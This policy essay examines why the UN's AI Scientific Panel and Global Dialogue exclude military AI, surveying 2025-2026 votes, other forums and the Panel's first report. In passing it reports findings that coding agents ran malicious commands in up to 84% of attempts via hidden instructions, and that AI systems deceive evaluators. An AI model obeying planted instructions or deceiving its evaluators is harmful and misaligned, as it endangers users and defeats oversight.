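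Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that speakers at the UN discussion covered automatic targeting and decision support systems. His example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgment, and that AI errors would kill civilians or escalate a conflict. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge, but participants did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

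Most states wanted the UN to continue its work on military AI, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported a new UN process. Russia submitted a working paper and said it did not object to a multilateral dialogue, provided it worked by consensus and involved all the big powers.

The sponsors then had to decide whether to launch a working group at the First Committee's October meeting, a month before the CCW's members decided the future of the GGE. The group might overlap with whatever the CCW's members chose to do, but the sponsors could lose momentum by waiting. It is unclear whether they went ahead.

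### Nuclear command, the Disarmament Commission and REAIM

In late 2025 the Assembly also passed its first resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the UN lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the demand has little force while most nuclear-armed states oppose it.

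The Disarmament Commission achieved less. Many states wanted it to agree on recommendations about emerging technologies in 2026, but the United States opposed putting the subject on the agenda, again citing sovereignty. *Just Security* reports that the Commission could therefore meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Russia still proposed the Commission in June as the venue for talks on military AI, a proposal *Just Security* calls perhaps mischievous.

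Outside the UN, the REAIM summits have brought governments together with companies and researchers. Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* traces the series from The Hague in February 2023 to Seoul in September 2024. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, and Kenya plans to host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The United States has been less hostile to REAIM than to the UN. But the organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia calls the process "destructive". REAIM can reach the people who build the technology, but it can't replace a forum open to every state.

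### Do the existing forums suffice?

Russia's vote against resolution 80/58 is consistent with its case for the exclusion. Russia explained its vote partly by saying that the existing forums were enough and a new one was unnecessary. Its later conduct makes that argument harder to accept, because Russia itself obstructed the CCW. The Disarmament Commission also had no working agenda item on the subject, though the United States was responsible for that.

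In June, Russia insisted that any new dialogue work by consensus, which suggests that it cares more about keeping a veto than about avoiding duplication. That is a respectable position for a military power that does not want others to write its rules, and many other states also see consensus as a protection. The United States goes further and does not want the UN to govern military AI at all.

Supporters of the exclusion can still take something from these two years. By June 2026 governments had discussed nearly every aspect of military AI in a UN meeting open to all of them. This weakens the case for bringing the subject into the Dialogue, which has only two days a year for all of civilian AI. (Russia would have to make this point with some embarrassment, having voted against the meeting.)

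The exchanges do much less to replace what the Panel might have provided, as a comparison of each forum's sources of evidence shows.

| Forum | Subject | How it decides | Main source of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGE on LAWS | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Government delegations, statements from outside groups |
| General Assembly process on military AI | Military AI in general | Majority vote on resolutions; the 2026 exchanges decided nothing | Written submissions, invited speakers |
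| UN Disarmament Commission | Disarmament in general | Consensus | Government delegations |
| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | States choose whether to endorse the outcome | Governments, companies, researchers |

Like the two forums that Russia named, the General Assembly process and REAIM have no standing scientific assessment. The Assembly came closest with the Secretary-General's report, but that was a response to a single request. UNODA also had to write a factual summary of the Geneva exchanges for the First Committee. A summary of this kind can include delegates' concerns about errors in targeting systems without establishing how common those errors are.

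UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, may fill part of the gap. On 17 June 2026 it launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, a permanent platform for research, dialogue and training. The Centre's staff could well produce better work on weapons than a panel of generalists. But the Assembly did not appoint them, and governments have not committed to receiving a yearly report from them, as they have with the Panel.

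Klare and Just Security describe proposals from Geneva for rules, voluntary measures and a working group of governments, but none for a scientific body. Iran had come closer to proposing one in the First Committee the previous November. According to the UN Transcripts record, its representative said that understanding of AI's implications for peace and security "remains limited", and that a "comprehensive and inclusive study" should come before any decision on whether new law was needed. Iran did not say who should carry out the study, and it abstained on the resolution. Its proposal could also have served as a reason for delay, since decisions about new law would have had to wait for the study.

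## How the Panel and the Dialogue worked within the limit in 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. It had created the Panel without a vote six months earlier, but the United States asked for a vote on the appointments. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She urged the UN to keep to its "core missions", listing international peace and security first among them.

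If peace and security are the UN's proper business, a UN scientific panel has more reason to study AI in targeting than AI in schools, which is almost an argument against excluding military AI. But in December the United States had voted against UN talks on military AI, so it was almost certainly not proposing that the panel study it instead.

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine explained that the expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. Russia neither opposed the appointments nor abstained, although it had voted against both of the Assembly's general resolutions on military AI. That fits the theory that excluding military AI kept Russia from opposing the Panel and the Dialogue. The exclusion did not win over the United States, which objected to the UN having such bodies at all.

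### The briefing of 19 June

In March the Panel's members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They then formed seven working groups, including one on security and environmental effects. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, according to its *FAQ*, so the members had to decide for themselves where the military domain began.

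Some governments still restated the limit when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, two days after the UN's exchanges on military AI had ended in Geneva. Through an interpreter, Russia said it expected the Panel's work to "pertain purely to the non-military area" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). India asked for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate, scope, and modalities" but did not mention the military.

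Bengio replied that the Panel had left out questions that were really about military applications because its mandate clearly required it to. But he maintained that the Panel could still consider security. The same knowledge that lets an AI system write software also lets it do damage, he said, and criminals and terrorists could exploit it too.

Under this approach, the Panel can study a dangerous capability as long as the danger comes from civilians. The European Union seemed to accept this distinction when it suggested thematic briefs on cybersecurity and on malicious use by "non-state actors". No delegation at the briefing asked the Panel to study military AI.

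### What the Panel wrote about security

The preliminary report came out on 1 July. In a short passage on scope, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that it had not addressed military applications or lethal autonomous weapons because resolution 79/325 "explicitly limits" its activities to the non-military domain. The Panel evidently treated the clause as binding even though it is in the preamble. It also applied the clause to chemical and biological misuse, which the clause does not name, excluding them "to the extent that they concern military domain".

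Elsewhere in the report, the Panel touched on war and security in these places:

| Subject | What the Panel wrote |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | AI can find and exploit flaws in software that critical infrastructure depends on, and attackers can hijack AI agents |
| Chemical and biological misuse | AI is lowering the expertise needed to make bioengineered agents, but scientists understand the size of the risk poorly |
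| Influence operations | AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus |
| Armed conflict | It puts pressure on food supplies, and monitoring systems use data on it to track hunger |
| National security | It gives countries a reason to want computing power at home and to restrict access to the strongest models |

When the Panel identified who was behind cyberattacks and biological misuse, it named criminals, "private actors" and "non-State actors". Its report mentions governments in other roles, such as using surveillance systems and controlling the media, but not as hackers. This omission is odd, because states run some of the most capable hacking operations. It may also be more cautious than the clause requires, since many intelligence agencies are civilian and a state that steals trade secrets is not obviously acting for a military purpose.

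The chapter on security is otherwise broad, covering attacks on infrastructure, AI systems that deceive their evaluators, loss of human control, synthetic media, and the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes. The members warned of a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries but did not discuss an arms race. They also left out automated targeting and decision support systems, which governments had discussed in Geneva two weeks earlier.

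The Panel separately listed seven areas with too little evidence for confident conclusions. Military AI is not on that list because the Panel treated it as outside its mandate. Governments reading the report therefore learn that the Panel excluded military AI, but not how much scientists know about it.

The exclusion only partly explains this. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel could not be comprehensive in the few months between its appointment and July. Even without the clause, the first report might have covered military AI in only a page or two.

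### Guterres and the first Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. At the June briefing, El Salvador had listed the planned themes as the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps between countries, safe and reliable systems, and human rights.

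In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that the meeting dealt only with civilian systems but said the technology "does not respect that line", since armed forces were already using the same chips and models in war (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He called lethal autonomous weapons "killer robots" and said international law must ban them.

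The clause says that the Dialogue's activities "do not refer to" AI for military purposes. On a literal reading, Guterres broke this limit before the discussion had started. But he raised the weapons only after setting out four priorities for civilian AI (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency). He also noted that states were already discussing the weapons elsewhere, and he did not ask the Dialogue to take them up.

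The co-chairs identified four points on which views were converging, and military AI was not among them. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation.

Civil-society groups had wanted more. Their joint account of the meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, listed matters they thought the co-chairs should recognise. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, these included red lines against "lethal-force AI applications" and against AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The groups cited the American-led resolution of 2024, which is mostly about civilian AI. Their wording does not necessarily breach the exclusion of military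 AI, since police forces also use lethal force and terrorists also want nuclear material.

### A model that finds software flaws

The Panel's longest discussion of a security problem concerns Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. In April 2026 AI developers and large technology and financial institutions began using such models to find flaws in widely used software. According to the Panel, one model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

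This work counts as non-military under either reading of the clause, because its developers and users are civilian and its purpose is to repair software. The Panel can assess how good the models are, how quickly defenders can patch the flaws the models find, and who should have access. It can even assess the damage an attack on a power grid would do, because civilians would suffer much the same harm whoever the attacker was.

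When a defence ministry finds a flaw in Firefox and keeps it secret for use in a war, Firefox users stay exposed to anyone else who discovers it. The Panel named "vulnerability disclosure norms" as a question for international policy, but its mandate doesn't allow it to examine the military's reasons for withholding a flaw. The UN process on military AI could take this up, since the organisers of the June exchanges asked how civilian models might affect cybersecurity. Companies and independent testers can measure the models, but military agencies probably know most about the secret flaws and have little reason to publish what they know.

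### A commercial system that selects targets

Klare reported that US forces used the Maven Smart System in Iran in 2026. The American company Palantir supplies the software, but the use is still military because the forces use it to choose what to strike. The Panel therefore can't assess how well Maven worked.

A general-purpose model that an army rents like any other customer is a harder case. The Panel can study the model, and several of its findings would interest an officer:

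- Language models can present invented facts fluently, and users often take confident language as a sign of accuracy.
- Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, by hiding instructions in material that the agents read.
- Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the results.

The last finding bears directly on the argument about human control of weapons, and diplomats in Geneva are free to quote it. Much of the science is the same for civilian and military systems, and governments can draw the military conclusions themselves, so the exclusion does less harm than it might seem to.

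The Panel's members wrote that evaluators must examine "the deployed system including model, tools, environment and users", not the model alone. In a war, the environment includes an enemy who is trying to deceive the system, and the users may have minutes to decide. Results from an office or a hospital may therefore not apply to military use. By the Panel's own standard, somebody needs to study AI systems as the military deploys them, but the Panel is not allowed to do this.

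UNIDIR's new centre on AI and security could do so, as could independent institutes such as SIPRI. None of them can make an army hand over its records of mistaken strikes, and the Panel couldn't either, even if states let it cover military AI. Armed forces can test their own systems with full access to the data, but outsiders would have to trust the results.

### An autonomous weapon

An army drone that finds and attacks tanks without further human approval fails both tests. The Panel may assess the parts it shares with civilian machines, such as image recognition or navigation without a satellite signal. It may not say how often these parts would lead the drone to attack a bus. That subject belongs to the GGE on LAWS, which has no scientific panel.

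An armed police robot that chose its own targets would be a lethal autonomous weapon outside the military domain, so the clause would seem to let the Panel study it. But the members ruled out lethal autonomous weapons without an exception for the police. They may not have had this case in mind. The GGE is unlikely to cover it, because states agreed in November to base its work on humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Only the UN's human rights bodies would then be left to study such weapons, unless the Panel reads its mandate slightly more broadly next time.

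### A gap or a protection?

Critics can now cite the Panel's own statement that no other permanent UN body has the job of regularly assessing the science of AI. If so, the exclusion leaves military AI without such a body. The other forums have not made up for this. In its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI described many international conversations about AI and peace as still exploratory, with governments working on terminology and listing their concerns.

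Some questions also fall between the UN's civilian and military work on AI. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, published in November 2025, argues that the debate about AI and peace had for years focused almost exclusively on military applications and neglected civilian ones. As one example, SIPRI warned that the open release of highly capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete in military technology. The Panel devoted a page to open models, discussing their value to developing countries and their use by criminals, but not their use by armed forces.

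The case for the limit rests on independence and consensus. India came closest to making this case in June, when it said that the terms of reference reflected a carefully negotiated balance and that preserving it would maintain confidence in the Panel. But India was defending the terms as a whole and did not single out the military clause.

The Panel's membership provides a more concrete argument for the limit. It includes scientists from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. They serve in a personal capacity, but most have careers and families in places where a government might take offence. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. American and Iranian scientists would have found it much harder to agree on how well Maven had identified targets in Iran, only weeks after US forces had used it there.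 Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member would also have carried more weight if the Panel had been assessing drones in Ukraine.

These are good reasons to keep the Panel from judging particular wars, but weaker reasons to keep it from summarising research on military systems in general. Bengio said that no member can veto the majority's view, and that a member who disagrees can have this stated in the report. Members can't make recommendations, and Bengio thought that doing so would quickly politicise the Panel. They also managed to write about two politically sensitive subjects, state control of the media and Romania's annulled presidential election.

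The February vote shows that excluding military AI could not guarantee consensus. The Panel started work despite US opposition. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the Panel can survive opposition from one great power but might not survive it from two or three. This seems to be the best remaining argument for the clause, and it depends on a guess about how Russia and China would have reacted without it.

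### When states can reopen the limit

The Panel will produce its first full annual report for the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York in May 2027. A government could question the exclusion of military AI in the co-chairs' consultations on "common understandings", but the Dialogue has no power to change the exclusion.

The General Assembly has the power to widen the Panel's mandate, and can use it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The red lines that civil-society groups requested in July are the closest thing to a proposal so far, but they would prohibit certain uses of AI rather than widen the mandate. The Panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", without suggesting any.

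States could amend the clause rather than keep or delete it. They could leave the Dialogue civilian, which would address most of the worry about duplicate negotiations, and let the Panel summarise published research on military AI for the First Committee. A smaller change would restore the wording of the June 2025 draft, which said only that the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. Russia would probably resist either change, and supporters of the change would then have to decide whether to force a vote.

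The Panel's current members would still be serving after any change in late 2027, since their terms run until 11 February 2029. The UN selected them for their knowledge of AI and its effects on society, not for expertise in warfare. Until new members arrive, a chapter on military AI would have to rely heavily on outside specialists, whom the Panel may already consult informally.
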